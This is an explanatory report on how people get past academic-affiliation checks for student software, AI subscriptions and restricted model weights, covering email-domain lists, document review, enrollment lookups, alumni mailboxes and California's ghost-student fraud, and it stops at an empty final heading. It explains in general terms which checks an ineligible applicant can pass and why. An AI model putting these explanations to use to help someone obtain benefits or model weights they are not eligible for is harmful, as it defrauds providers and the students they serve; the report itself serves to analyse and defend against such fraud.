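# Fraud against academic-affiliation checks in software and cloud access programs

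## What an academic-affiliation check is meant to prove

An affiliation check tests whether a person currently belongs to an academic institution. Software makers, cloud providers and AI companies run these checks before giving students and researchers things that other people must pay for or cannot get, such as developer tools, computing credit, an AI subscription or the files of a non-public model. People who do not qualify get through with bought or stolen email addresses, accounts left over from an old degree, fake enrollments and forged documents.

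The code-hosting company GitHub runs a typical check for its student program, GitHub Education. Under its current rules, a university student who applies must be at least 13 and working toward a degree or diploma, and she has to prove it. If recent applicants from her university succeeded with their university email addresses, she must also add hers to her GitHub account and confirm that she can receive mail there. If her university doesn't issue email addresses, she sends an official web page or letter saying so, and shows her enrollment with a dated school ID, a class schedule, a transcript or a letter from the school. Approved students get a set of professional tools for free.

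GitHub checks because those tools are worth money, and other companies provide much of that value. In a 2019 guide, *How to get the GitHub Student Developer Pack without a student ID*, GitHub valued the offers in its student pack at over $12,000 per student, called them "an attractive target for bad actors" and said it had committed to its sponsors to guard them. In January 2020, after 22 new partners joined, it raised the figure to more than $200,000 (GitHub, 2020). GitHub described the increase as a doubling, which does not fit the $12,000 figure unless the total had already risen sharply in between, so both numbers are only a rough guide to what a fraudster gains.

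The pack now includes Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, which costs the company money each time a student uses it. Nearly two million students were using it free in March 2026, according to an email from GitHub (2026). A month later, GitHub paused new free trials of Copilot Pro, which are separate from the student program, citing "a significant rise in abuse" (GitHub, 2026).

### Four claims in one approval

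When GitHub approves the student, it accepts that she is a particular real person, that her institution is real, that she currently belongs to it, and that she will use the access as agreed, which includes keeping to a single personal account.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. A graduate whose university mailbox still works is a real person from a real institution who no longer belongs to it. A ghost student is a false or stolen identity enrolled at a college, usually to collect aid or obtain an account. The college is real and has a record of the student, but the person named in it never applied or does not exist. An enrolled student who lends out her login has told the provider the truth about herself but still breaks the agreement. Whether an institution counts as real depends partly on the provider's criteria. SheerID, a verification vendor (a company that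 checks student status for other companies), tells clients that countries differ in what they count as a legitimate school, and that including non-degree trade schools could let in schools like "Joe's Mechanic Training School".

The claim about use differs because it concerns the future. A provider can collect a promise and keep some means of finding anyone who breaks it, but finding them depends on the identity claim having been true. Scholarly publishers, who also deal with invented researchers, separate these matters in a draft identity framework. Slides from ChronosHub list individual identity, proof of academic legitimacy and accountability separately, and define accountability as "a route to consequences". Until January 2026, the preprint server arXiv let affiliation stand in for good conduct, and a first-time submitter needed only an email address from a reputable institution (Library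 Learning Space, 2026). Fraudulent submissions kept rising, and arXiv now requires newcomers to get an endorsement from an established author in their field.

Genomics has a technical standard that records most of these claims separately. The GA4GH Passport, a specification from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, uses signed statements called visas to help data holders decide who may open sensitive datasets. One type of visa gives a person's affiliation and role, another records that somebody has recognized the person as a researcher, another records that the person has accepted a given set of terms, and another links several accounts to one user. Each visa names the organization making the statement and gives the dates when the statement was made and when it expires. It can also record whose authority the statement rests on: the user, a colleague, the institution's computer system,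 an official with power to bind the institution, or a data access committee. A data holder that requires a particular authority must refuse the visa if this field is blank.

GA4GH's registered access tier requires a researcher visa and a terms visa. It does not require affiliation, so in this scheme being a researcher and belonging to a university are separate facts. None of the standard visa types certifies that anyone has done identity proofing, which is a check that the applicant is a particular real person, usually with government ID and a live image.

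### The kinds of check in use

In an email check, the provider compares the part of an address after the @ sign with an academic domain list, which contains email domains that belong to schools. It then sends a link or code to the address and accepts whoever responds. This shows at most that somebody could read that mailbox at that moment. It does not identify the reader, and it is evidence of current enrollment only if the school closes mailboxes when people leave and opens none before they arrive. In *Swot*, leereilly, who built the domain list behind GitHub's program, warned that someone who verifies a Stanford address could be faculty, staff, an alumnus or an outside contractor.

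GitHub accepts an address as sole proof only if the school gives addresses exclusively to registered students. It asks for a document if the school has what GitHub calls "lax email policies", such as issuing addresses before students have paid to enroll. The claim that an applicant is currently affiliated therefore rests on GitHub's opinion of how her school manages accounts in general. SheerID trusts email verification less, enabling it by default only where better sources are scarce, such as for secondary schools abroad. The Vermont College of Fine Arts (VCFA) has advised its students that SheerID will not accept a .edu address as evidence because it does not prove current enrollment.

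**Document review.** The applicant uploads an enrollment document, such as a student card, transcript, timetable or letter, and a reviewer compares it with what the applicant typed into a form. SheerID's reviewers, a mix of people and software, look for the first and last name, the school's name spelled the same or nearly the same, and a date in the current academic year. For YouTube's student plan, SheerID requires a date within the last three months, and the print date does not count. The reviewer then approves the application, refuses it or asks for more documentation. The published requirements do not include a call to the school. A match shows that the uploaded image agrees with the form, but the applicant supplied both, so the method is open to forgery.

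Genuine documents can prove different things, so programs differ on which ones they accept. GitHub refuses letters of acceptance because an admitted applicant may choose another school. SheerID accepts them for clients who want to include college-bound American high-school seniors.

**Lookup in enrollment records.** The applicant provides a few personal details, and the provider or its vendor searches for a matching record at the source. SheerID's forms typically have fewer than five fields, and the company looks for an active record in more than 200,000 data sources. In the United States, the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit, holds the main collection of enrollment records, which nearly 3,600 institutions report to it. Its data cover 97% of enrolled students, according to its *Tapping Into the Campus Economy* (2025), and it sells lookups to businesses that want to stop former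 students from keeping their discounts. The error codes in deverus' *Education verification with National Student Clearinghouse* show that a query needs a first name, last name and birth date, and sometimes all or part of a Social Security number.

A match is much better evidence of current membership than a mailbox, because it comes from the school's own data, which the applicant cannot edit. That data can be out of date, though. Washington State University sends its data monthly, according to its *Enrollment verification* page, so someone who withdrew last week may still appear as enrolled. The lookup also establishes only that a student with that name and birth date exists, so a separate check is needed to confirm that the applicant is that student.

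**University login.** The applicant signs in to the outside service by entering her university password on a page the university hosts. The university then tells the provider that the sign-in succeeded and, if asked, what her role is. Internet2, the American universities' networking consortium, lists the shared vocabulary of roles as faculty, student, staff, alum, member, affiliate, employee and library-walk-in. A provider that checks only that the sign-in succeeded would therefore admit alumni and library visitors. The Australian Access Federation's version, described in its *VerifID Integration* guide, returns true or false for each role in question.

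Institutions share terms such as "student" and "faculty", but each sets its own criteria for who qualifies. GA4GH notes that "faculty" can range from someone who does research to someone in education who works with students. A login also doesn't show who typed the password.

Vendors often run these checks in sequence. SheerID checks records first, then university login, then email if the program allows it, and asks for documents only when all of these fail. Google uses SheerID's sequence for its free year of AI Pro, a paid AI subscription. The free year is now open only to students in the US, and Google warns that manual review of uploaded documents can take 48 hours. Since passing any step is enough, an ineligible applicant has to defeat only the weakest one available. A good records lookup spares honest students the upload, but a forger who fails it can still go on to the document stage.

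### False acceptance and false rejection

An academic-affiliation check can accept an ineligible applicant (a false acceptance) or reject an eligible one (a false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of ineligible applicants the check accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of eligible applicants it rejects. A provider cannot calculate either rate from the check's results alone, because it also needs to know who was actually eligible.

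False rejections tend to come to light because students complain. GitHub's 2019 guide reproduces a message from an applicant who objected, after his third failed attempt, that Indian schools do not issue the email addresses GitHub asks for; he later got in with dated proof. Blurry photographs and undated cards cause other refusals. A false acceptance produces no complaint. The *Swot* developer advised watching for sudden traffic from bargain-hunting websites or a surge of requests from one school, and GitHub monitors academic domains for such trends. This monitoring can detect abuse by many people at once, but it will probably miss a single careful impostor.

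Stricter checks usually admit fewer ineligible people but reject more eligible ones, and some eligible people will leave before finishing. In a SheerID consumer survey that Rijo reported in *SheerID* (2026), 43% said they would abandon a discount that asked for a national ID and 38% would quit if asked for more information than they expected, while only 12% minded the number of steps. SheerID has an interest in that result because its student checks rely mostly on school records and documents, and a shopper who gives up a discount loses less than a researcher who gives up a dataset. Still, a count of rejections may miss people who abandon their applications. STM, the publishers' association behind the draft identity framework, recommends alternative routes because legitimate researchers do not all have access to the same means of proving who they are (*New digital identity framework aims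 to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing*).

### Restricted weights

The same checks also control access to restricted weights, which are AI model parameter files that developers give only to approved applicants. GitHub can cancel a Copilot account the day it discovers a fraud, but a developer cannot take back weights it has sent to the wrong person, who can then run and copy them.

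Developers have used affiliation to choose recipients because they wanted outside scientists to study models that few universities could afford to train, without releasing the files to everyone. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta's February announcement of its language model, offered access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories, in order to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Affiliation is easy to ask about, roughly separates noncommercial research from business, and suggests that an institution could hold the applicant to the terms. But it is weak evidence of what the applicant intends, and copies of LLaMA leaked soon after the release.

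Some developers still check little more than an applicant's email address. Paige's page for *Virchow2*, a model for analyzing images of human tissue, requires the email on an applicant's account to match an institutional address and has the applicant attest that the stated affiliation is correct. The rule led to the false rejection of a postdoctoral researcher, Narminio, who had requested an earlier Virchow model. In *Access Rejected*, Narminio asked why the request had failed, learned that the account used the wrong email address, changed it and got the files.

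The request form for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, covers all four claims, though unevenly. Applicants support their identity with a typed name and a Google account. They support the institution's existence with its website or, if it has none, any public page confirming that it exists, such as a LinkedIn page. An organizational email address supports current membership, and the applicant agrees to noncommercial terms. According to instructions from Boston University, applicants also state whether they plan to share the files with colleagues at the same organization, for example on a central computing cluster, so one approval can serve many people whom Google never checked. Successful applicants receive a download link by email, and each file carries an identifier specific to the form submission. Google keeps the records to investigate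 breaches of the terms. It can trace an unauthorized copy to the form, but can identify the applicant from the form only if the details on it were true.

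## Email checks and addresses that do not show current enrollment

Google DeepMind, Paige and GitHub accept an institutional email address as evidence of an applicant's affiliation. Software can check an address almost instantly without the provider contacting the school, so the method is practical for programs with millions of applicants. When leereilly retired the original *Swot* list in September 2025, a farewell note said, half in jest, that the list had saved hundreds of thousands of hours of manual review.

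JetBrains, which makes code editors and other programming tools, now maintains the list and uses it to decide which students and teachers get its products free. More than three million students use those tools, according to JetBrains (2025). Students can apply for a free license with a university email address, an ISIC card (an international student ID), an approved GitHub student account or other official proof of enrollment. The email route has four steps.

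The software splits the address at the @ sign and looks for the domain on the academic domain list. Universities often divide a domain into subdomains for departments or groups, so the software also tries shorter versions. *educhk*, a free checker that its developer rebuilds every morning from JetBrains' data, looks up cs.stanford.edu, then stanford.edu, then edu. If the domain matches, JetBrains emails a link to the applicant's full address. When someone clicks the link, JetBrains treats both the address and the applicant's student status as confirmed. The applicant can download the tools once JetBrains approves the application.

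The check infers student status from the email domain. The domain identifies only the school, so the result would be the same for everyone with an address there. leereilly's program returned "true" for any University of Strathclyde address, and a second function returned the university's name. Neither function returned a role or a date.

### What a .edu ending shows

A provider could accept every address that ends in .edu instead of using a list. In the United States this is a fairly good test of whether the institution is real. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, has run the .edu domain since October 2001 under an agreement with the Department of Commerce. Its *General FAQs* describe the domain as intended for accredited American postsecondary institutions. Daily Lobo's *board certifies edu domains* (2004) explained that the accreditation has to come from an agency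 on the Department of Education's list. EDUCAUSE's *edu Policy Rules and Procedures* also forbid schools from selling, trading or leasing their domain names.

EDUCAUSE's published eligibility rules apply only to .edu names approved on or after October 29, 2001. Organizations that registered before the agreement began may keep renewing whether or not they would qualify today, according to EDUCAUSE's *edu policy*. Peter DeBlois, then EDUCAUSE's director of communication, told the Daily Lobo in 2004 that he knew of holders who did not meet the criteria, but that taking their names away would violate the agreement. At that time 7,497 sites had .edu names, but DeBlois did not say how many of them did not meet the criteria. leereilly's examples include america.edu, which does not belong to a school, and duep.edu, which belongs to a real university in Ukraine that today's rules would exclude as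 foreign.

EDUCAUSE's rules also cover only who may register a .edu domain, and the school that holds the domain decides who gets a mailbox. SheerID's *edu Fraud Alert* (April 2012) warned companies that relied on .edu addresses that anyone, student or not, could now get one online. The alert is weak evidence of how often this happened, because SheerID sold an alternative to .edu checks and gave no figures. Still, the weakness it described did not depend on accreditation, and stricter rules for registering domains would not have removed it.

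Outside the United States, the operator of each country's internet domain decides whether to reserve part of it for schools. Britain has .ac.uk, which leereilly considers a guarantee that the holder is a British university or college. German universities register directly under .de, as other organizations do, so the form of an address does not distinguish the Free University of Berlin (fu-berlin.de) from a soccer team (bvb.de). Lugansk State Medical University in Ukraine used lsmu.com. A provider that accepted only .edu and .ac.uk would wrongly reject students at these universities, so leereilly built a list of individual schools' domains.

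### How a school gets onto the list

Anyone with a GitHub account can propose an addition to JetBrains' list of school domains. The list has one text file per domain, with the school's official name on the first line, and a volunteer submits a new file as a pull request, a public request to change a project's files. In *My institutional email address is not accepted. Can I still apply?*, JetBrains tells applicants whose address it does not recognize to submit the file themselves. In the instructions for its version of leereilly's *Swot*, JetBrains says it checks each request by hand, usually within three business days, and that the check goes faster if the submitter links to the school's website, a qualifying course and evidence that the school gives that domain to enrolled students.

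The volume of requests is large for a manual process. A June 2024 request to add BIMM University Berlin was number 21,064 in JetBrains' *Pull requests*. The actual number of requests by then was lower, because GitHub numbers other entries, such as bug reports, in the same sequence. The list now holds more than 25,000 academic domains, by *educhk*'s count.

To qualify, a school must offer at least one computing-related course that lasts a year or longer, and it must be either a recognized institution that students attend in person or an accredited online one. JetBrains requires only online schools to provide a dedicated email address that students lose when they graduate. A university with a campus can therefore let its graduates keep their addresses for life and still meet every written requirement for the list. JetBrains appears to have expected this problem mainly at online schools and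 left it unaddressed at the institutions that issue most academic addresses.

Adding a domain to JetBrains' list also admits all of its subdomains. If highlands.edu is listed, student.highlands.edu passes too, so JetBrains tells volunteers not to submit subdomains separately. This saves work and avoids false rejections, because a university may use separate subdomains for students and teachers and create new ones at any time. But it also admits any subdomain the university has set aside for other people. JetBrains therefore encourages volunteers to list separate student and teacher subdomains, if the university has them, when alumni, research staff and others outside teaching share the main domain.

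Research staff appear in that advice because JetBrains' program is for education, so a laboratory scientist who gets a student license is a false acceptance. A developer offering restricted weights to academics may want to include that scientist but exclude a first-year undergraduate with a valid address at the same university. A company that uses the list for another purpose therefore also adopts JetBrains' criteria for who is eligible.

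More than ten other software packages redistribute JetBrains' list of academic domains, according to *educhk*, whose developer found them old or out of date. An outdated copy lacks new schools and keeps domains that JetBrains has since stopped trusting. *educhk* keeps three sets of domains: academic ones, a "stoplist" of exceptions such as alumni.stanford.edu, and domains that people have abused. Its main test excludes the stoplist automatically, but developers have to run a separate test for abuse. Even with a current copy, a website that runs only the main test would keep accepting an abused domain for as long as that domain stayed on the academic list.

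### Valid addresses without current enrollment

Some people who are not students hold academic addresses that their universities properly issued, so they can pass an email check without stealing or forging anything. The check fails because the provider is wrong about when universities open and close mailboxes.

Some schools create a mailbox for applicants as soon as they admit them, to send information about housing and fees, but those applicants may then enroll elsewhere. Under its "lax email policies" rule, GitHub asks applicants from such schools for a dated document, as it also does when it has not verified a school's domain. The rule puts the cutoff at payment, which is sensible because a person who has paid is much more likely to attend than one who has only been admitted. However, the rule depends on GitHub knowing when each school creates its mailboxes, and GitHub does not publish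 a list of the schools it has put in this group.

GitHub also refuses to approve two accounts with the same academic address. This prevents people from using one address to collect the benefits repeatedly, but it does not stop someone who has addresses at two schools, or an admitted applicant who uses her address once.

**Short-course and online learners.** A well-known university may have a few thousand degree students and many more people taking a single online class. In 2021, someone was selling advertisements disguised as posts on Harvard's blogging platforms. *Using Fake Student Accounts to Shill Brands* (Schneier, 2021) quotes a news report in which a Harvard spokesperson said the scammers got their accounts by signing up for online classes and using the email address that came with registration. By Harvard's account, the university issued the addresses through its ordinary process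 to people who had registered for a class, possibly under invented names, so nobody had to break into a student's mailbox. Harvard said it was working to crack down on the fake students.

The $300 price in that report was for an advertisement, so it doesn't show what an address cost. The scammers also wanted Harvard's name on their posts and had no evident interest in student software. But leereilly gives harvard.edu as an example of a domain that passes, and a software company relying on an email check alone would probably have accepted the same addresses. JetBrains' requirement of a year-long course would not have helped, because it applies to the school. Harvard meets it, so everyone with a Harvard address passes, including a person registered for a class of a few weeks. Fake applicants to full degree programs also take advantage of colleges issuing accounts before they know much about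 the person.

Universities also give email addresses to visiting researchers, outside contractors and people at partner institutions. Many of them have a real connection to the university, and some do research there. Whether they qualify depends on the program's rules, but a provider that checks only the email address cannot apply those rules, because a contractor's address can look the same as a professor's.

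Alumni are probably the largest of these groups. Some universities let graduates keep their student mailbox. Others close it and offer a forwarding address, which sends mail to a personal account. A forwarding address is enough to pass an email check, because the graduate can open the provider's link from a personal inbox.

The domain matters more. If a university gives graduates addresses at a separate subdomain, as Stanford does with alumni.stanford.edu, JetBrains can put that subdomain on the stoplist and reject all of those addresses without affecting students. No domain list can separate graduates from students if graduates keep the addresses they had as students. Universities can also move alumni addresses from a separate domain to the one students use. A reader commenting on Schneier's post, who graduated from Berkeley in the 1970s, wrote that the university had done this years earlier,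 replacing an alumni address at a separate domain with one at berkeley.edu. That is one person's recollection, but such a change would make checks that had rejected these graduates accept them, even if JetBrains and GitHub changed nothing.

The best evidence of how much alumni accounts matter is JetBrains's reply, in *Request for Review of Educational License Denial*, to a student who had asked why it was blocking his Brazilian university's domain. JetBrains named large-scale fraud as one reason it rejects academic domains, but said the most common reason "by far" was that the university let students keep their email after graduation. The company gave no numbers, but it sees applications from thousands of schools and has no obvious interest in playing down fraud.

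### A graduate who renews every year

A student who uses her university address to get a free JetBrains license in September of her final year is correctly approved. If she keeps her mailbox after graduating in June, she can pass the same check when the license is due for renewal that September. JetBrains asks for proof of student status again, but she only needs an address whose domain is on its list and access to the mailbox where it sends the confirmation link. She can renew the same way the following year.

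The email check worked as designed. It relies only on the domain and a response from the mailbox, and neither changed when the student graduated. JetBrains' terms forbid her to apply after graduation, so she is breaking the agreement, though she may hardly notice. She could legitimately use the 40% discount that JetBrains gives new graduates for two years, but she would still be paying for software that the email check would give her free.

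A graduate can keep passing an email check until her university closes her mailbox. If the mailbox stays open for *g* months after graduation and each approval lasts *r* months, she can renew just before it closes and keep free access for up to *g* + *r* months after she graduates. JetBrains approves students for a year at a time, so her access could last up to 12 months after graduation if the university closed mailboxes that day, up to 18 months with a six-month grace period, and indefinitely with a lifelong mailbox.

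More frequent checks reduce *r* and help when universities close accounts promptly, but a graduate with a lifelong mailbox would pass a monthly check as easily as a yearly one.

Longer approvals are more likely to outlast a student's enrollment, and the problem is worse when one company relies on another's decision. In the support thread *Sorry, ... email address is blocked. Please use another email address* (2025), a student at a Turkish university reported that his JetBrains license ran until September 2026 and his GitHub student benefits until August 2027. JetBrains accepts GitHub's approval as proof of student status. A student in his position who graduated in the summer of 2026 could present that approval in September, when it would be about a year old and no longer accurate. GitHub reduces this risk by excluding students whose degree ends in the current academic session, but an email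 address does not show a graduation date, so the exclusion depends on the applicant's own statement or on a document.

The number of graduates who still have university email addresses grows every year. If a university has 20,000 students, and 5,000 graduate each year and keep their mailboxes for life, it will have as many graduates with working addresses as students after four years. After ten years it will have 50,000, and they will hold five of every seven student and graduate mailboxes. Most of these graduates will never ask for student software, but the email check will wrongly accept nearly all who do, because the university's domain is on the approved list and they can still read their mail.

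### Blocking a school's domain

A provider that checks email addresses can adjust little except its list of accepted domains, so when too many ineligible people get through at one school, it can stop accepting the school's whole domain. JetBrains does this and publishes the domains it no longer trusts in a file alongside its academic list. In a 2024 post for Korean students, *학생 라이선스 발급이 안 되는 경우* (English version: *Why can't I get a student license?*), JetBrains said it blocks a school only when the number of confirmed license violations reaches a certain threshold. It did not reveal the threshold or explain how it detects violations. If the threshold is a plain count, as the wording suggests, a university with 50,000 students will reach it sooner than a college with 2,000, even if the same share of people at each break the rules.

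JetBrains staff have given several reasons for blocks. In *Jetbrains student access being blocked*, one of them told a student that outsiders had somehow obtained addresses at the domain, or that someone at the school had shared or sold account details. In the answer to Fernando, staff pointed mainly to alumni. In *email address is blocked*, JetBrains blamed addresses that schools had not "promptly recycled", unclear management policies or past misuse. Chen, who answers licensing questions for JetBrains, posted that explanation at least three times in November and December 2025. These explanations can all be true. Applying after graduation violates JetBrains' terms, so a university that gives alumni email accounts could pass the threshold even if nobody sold an account or stole a password.

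For the same reason, the length of the abused list would be a poor measure of fraud. *educhk* gives no total for it, and the only domain its instructions show as abused is gmail.com, which is not a school. The refusal message that students see is no more specific, giving two possible reasons: JetBrains cannot tell whether people at the domain are students, or the institution is subject to sanctions or export controls.

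Blocking a school's email domain stops graduates and outsiders from getting in with a working address, but it also makes all current students fail the email check, so they have to prove their status some other way. In April 2024, a Korean student in this position had to send JetBrains a certificate of enrollment issued within the last 60 days, either in English or in Korean with explanatory notes. JetBrains refused copies of student IDs and said that reviews took two to three weeks. The certificate was much better evidence of current enrollment than a working email address, because it could be at most 60 days out of date.

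Within months, on July 11, 2024, JetBrains stopped accepting documents from students and told them to apply for GitHub's student pack first and then connect their GitHub account. Its help pages now contradict each other. JetBrains' *Can I apply for a free individual educational license using official documents* says the company has not accepted such documents since July 2024, while JetBrains' *My institutional email address is blocked* tells students to upload one showing their name, their institution and the year of enrollment. The company's August 2025 announcement again listed official proof of enrollment as an option, and its support staff were requesting documents late that year, so it seems to have brought them back. It asked students in Taiwan for a student ID and a certificate for the current semester, and estimated that the process would take one or two weeks.

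The GitHub route did not always work either. JetBrains rejected Fernando and a student at Altınbaş University in Turkey even though GitHub had already approved both. GitHub may have examined a dated document from each of them, which would have been better evidence than their email addresses, but JetBrains still applied its domain block. When the Altınbaş student complained, Philip Torchinsky of JetBrains replied that people had severely abused the domain in the past but were no longer doing so. He removed the block and told the student to reapply in an hour. JetBrains had described the block as temporary, but it stayed in place after the abuse stopped, until the student complained.

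In the same thread, JetBrains turned down a student from the Faculty of Open Education at Anadolu University, also in Turkey, and this time it would not consider documents. JetBrains did not dispute that the student was enrolled. It objected that the faculty admits professionals who already work full-time and could use the tools in their jobs, which the license forbids. JetBrains was using the school to predict how an applicant would behave. The student answered that people chose the faculty because it was more affordable, and asked for a chance to prove that they were not working in the industry. JetBrains said it would reconsider only if the faculty considerably changed its policies.

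These blocks harm students, but only their universities can fix most of the causes. JetBrains called the situation "not ideal" in its post for Korean students and asked schools to discourage password reuse, turn on two-factor authentication, and help it identify people who falsely claim to be students. Better passwords would make mailboxes harder to steal, but they would not stop a graduate from passing the check if her university lets her keep hers. To prevent that, the university would have to close her account, move graduates to a separate subdomain, or report her current role through a university login.

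## Fake applicants who obtain real college accounts

Fraudsters trick some colleges into giving genuine accounts to people who do not exist. The software company then relies on the college's mistake, and an email check cannot detect the fraud because the address is genuine.

The best-documented cases come from California's 116 community colleges. State law requires them to accept any legitimate student, and nearly all students first apply through a shared website, CCCApply. Applicants sign an affidavit that their information is true, but many of the colleges do not independently verify anyone's identity or address, as CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization, reported in spring 2025. Reason Foundation's *Scammers take advantage of California community colleges' inadequate cybersecurity measures* says the application is entirely online and that applicants who complete it get a .edu address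 before the college decides whether to admit them.

State leaders asked applicants for little documentation partly because they had spent decades trying to make enrollment easier. John Hetts of the state Chancellor's Office, which oversees the colleges, told CalMatters that many students lack documents because they are homeless, undocumented or leaving foster care.

The colleges have tended to check identity later, when they are about to pay out money. Lundy-Wagner (2021), in *Admission Application Fraud and Financial Aid Fraud*, a memo from the Chancellor's Office, told colleges to confirm a student's identity before releasing financial aid. Before then, they relied mainly on an automated filter, which held suspicious applications until college staff marked them as real or fake. The filter learned from those decisions, but colleges were not required to make them. If the filter missed a fake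 application, a fraudster who wanted only a college email address could get one before anyone asked for ID.

### Email account fraud and financial-aid fraud

The Chancellor's Office calls this "email account fraud", which it defines in its *Fraud Frequently Asked Questions* as fraud that targets the .edu accounts colleges provide during admission or enrollment. It says such an account gives access to "free or discounted services". Fraudsters also use the accounts for spam and phishing.

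Financial aid is the larger motive, and stealing it takes longer. The *Fraud Prevention* page of the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office describes three stages: applying with no intention of studying, registering for classes with no intention of attending, and claiming aid. The Chancellor's Office reserves the term "ghost student" for people seeking at least one payment from a Pell Grant, the main federal grant for low-income students. To a software company, however, a false identity enrolled only to get a college email account is equally a ghost student.

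Some fraud rings recruit "straw students", who may apply under their own names in return for a share of the aid. Identity proofing would not catch those who do, because they have lied only about wanting to study.

The motives of seeking financial aid and seeking a college account overlap, since someone who fails to collect aid may still get an account. Gerut (2025), in *Colleges have a new worry*, wrote that the fake students arriving at community colleges wanted both the aid and the new email address. A security expert quoted in The Week's *'Ghost students' are stealing millions in student aid* said the address alone gives scammers "a veneer of legitimacy".

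CCCApply's *TUTORIAL* (2020), a guide for the colleges, provides the best evidence that many fraudsters wanted the email address itself. It reports that colleges saw an "immediate, dramatic decrease" in fraudulent applications after they limited new mailboxes to internal college messages. The guide gives no numbers, and some of the fraudsters may have moved to colleges without the limit. Still, the limit would hardly have deterred people who were after financial aid, and one college even exempted mail from the federal aid website. Many of the fake applicants at those colleges were therefore probably after the address.

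The guide dates from February 2020, just before the pandemic moved classes online and aid fraud increased, so the mix of motives has probably changed. Demand for addresses continued, though. Piedmont Exedra's *That student in your community college class could be a bot* (2021) found many videos explaining how to create fake student accounts to get free or cheaper software, shopping and music.

When a college blocks outside email to new mailboxes, a fake applicant can't receive the software company's confirmation link and so can't pass its email check. The colleges lifted this limit when a student registered for a class, but their rules differed. One college lifted it for anyone who had ever registered. Another planned to create a mailbox only on request, and only for someone enrolled in at least one class that term. An address from the second college would be better evidence of current enrollment,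 although a ghost student can register for a class too.

Once a fake applicant has registered, she can probably pass stronger checks than the email check, because the college has a record of her as an active student. If the college sends that record to the National Student Clearinghouse, a lookup will find it, and she knows which name and birth date to enter because she gave them to the college. A university login may report her role as "student". Both checks rely on the college's record, which is wrong. GitHub's payment cutoff is also less useful at a college where many students pay no tuition.

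### How many applications California suspects

California's figures cover applications that officials suspected were fraudulent, and officials may have flagged real applicants or missed fake ones. The figures also have different denominators. Most come from CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid*, published in spring 2026.

| Period | Suspected share | Share of what |
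|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 20% | Applicants statewide |
| January 2024 | About 25% | Applicants statewide |
| 2024 | About 34% | Applicants statewide |
| January to March 2025 | 64% | Applications to the Los Rios district that had already passed the state's filter |
| Spring 2026 | About 12% | Applications to the Los Rios district |

The 2021 figure is the least certain. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fake student bot accounts at California colleges* (2021), an August 2021 state memo described 20% of recent traffic on the application website as "malicious and bot-related". A program can generate a lot of traffic without completing many applications, so the share of applicants who were fake may have been different.

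CalMatters' 2026 article dates the 34% figure to spring 2025, but a CalMatters article published that spring gave it as the figure for 2024. ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026) also reports that officials identified nearly a third of the state's applicants in 2024 as fraudulent. Hetts said the 34% included only applications that the colleges had stopped.

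The state's filter could miss many fake applications. In early 2025, the Los Rios district, which serves the Sacramento area, suspected that 64% of its applications were fake. If a college had opened an email account for each of those applicants, most of the accounts would have gone to suspected fakes.

The fall to 12% a year later is large, but the district's share depends on how many fake applications the state's filter stops before they reach Los Rios. The share could fall even if fraudsters sent just as many. Gabe Ross, a district spokesperson, credited the improved filter, federal support and the district's own tools, and said it was hard to single out one cause. Officials in Sacramento and San Diego did say they were seeing fewer attempts.

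### Less stolen aid, and the new checks

Financial aid losses also fell. Between January and March 2025, fraudsters took nearly $5.6 million in federal aid and over $900,000 in state aid from the California colleges. By the time of CalMatters' 2026 article, the colleges had reported losing just under $1.5 million in federal aid and about $330,000 in state aid that spring. Even in the worst months, fraudsters received less than 1% of the aid the colleges distributed.

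Some of the apparent fall may disappear as more reports come in. CalMatters first reported just over $3 million in federal losses for early 2025, and that figure later rose to $5.6 million. If the 2026 total grew in the same proportion, it would reach about $2.8 million. That is still half the earlier loss, so the improvement is probably real.

Jory Hadsell, who works on technology for the Chancellor's Office, attributed it to better filtering and new detection software. In summer 2025 the office negotiated a contract with N2N Services that lets any college in the system buy the company's AI-based software at a discount. About two-thirds of the colleges use it. The Los Angeles district uses software from another company, Socure, and San Diego's staff screen applications by hand twice a week.

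Identity proofing came more slowly. The system's governing board voted in 2025 to require it of all students, but only about half were doing it by May 2026. Hadsell blamed part of the delay on the difficulty of verifying students under 18, a growing group at the colleges. He said the check was still optional and would become mandatory on July 1. The 2026 decline happened while fake applicants could still skip identity proofing, so it provides little evidence of what a universal requirement would achieve.

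The colleges' earlier experience is a reason for caution about early results. They added identity proofing by the company ID.me to the application at the beginning of 2024, and the Chancellor's Office said this halved confirmed fraudulent applications within two weeks. Yet the share of applications suspected to be fraudulent was higher for all of 2024 than the 25% reported that January. Fraudsters may have adapted, or the colleges may have become better at recognizing them.

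San Diego's colleges found that some applicants who had passed ID.me's identity check still looked fraudulent, so the district now screens everyone. One applicant there appeared on a video call with a valid-looking ID that matched their face. Staff became suspicious because the applicant seemed to log in from Nairobi one minute and Virginia the next. A provider that saw only the ID and the face would probably have approved this applicant.

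Colleges are also vulnerable when they make exceptions for people who cannot easily prove who they are. The Los Angeles district was more lenient with applicants who appeared to be homeless or to have been in foster care, until fraudsters took advantage. In 2024 it removed about a quarter of all class registrations as potentially fraudulent and began requiring almost all students to verify their identity. But in January 2025, as colleges raised money for students who had lost their homes in wildfires, enrollment at East Los Angeles College suddenly doubled. The district's deputy chancellor said many of the new students were probably fake.

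Teachers catch some of the fakes that get through. Heather Dodge, a librarian at Berkeley City College, asked the 35 students in her online course to introduce themselves on video. She dropped a few who sent nothing. Four others sent generic written answers, and she could not tell whether they were fake or just lacked a webcam. Two of the four later agreed to meet her on Zoom, and the district removed both. The two who never replied were still enrolled when CalMatters published her story, so their college accounts presumably still worked. Dodge also worried about how it would look to drop so many students, because the colleges' funding depends largely on enrollment.

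For email account fraud, the timing of a check matters as much as its accuracy. Confirming a student's identity before paying her, or dropping her from a class, can prevent aid theft, but by then she may have had her college email address for weeks. The fall in stolen aid is therefore only indirect evidence that fewer fake applicants are obtaining accounts. Mandatory identity proofing during the application could reduce both aid theft and account fraud if the college waits for the result before opening the mailbox.

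### Federal charges and estimates

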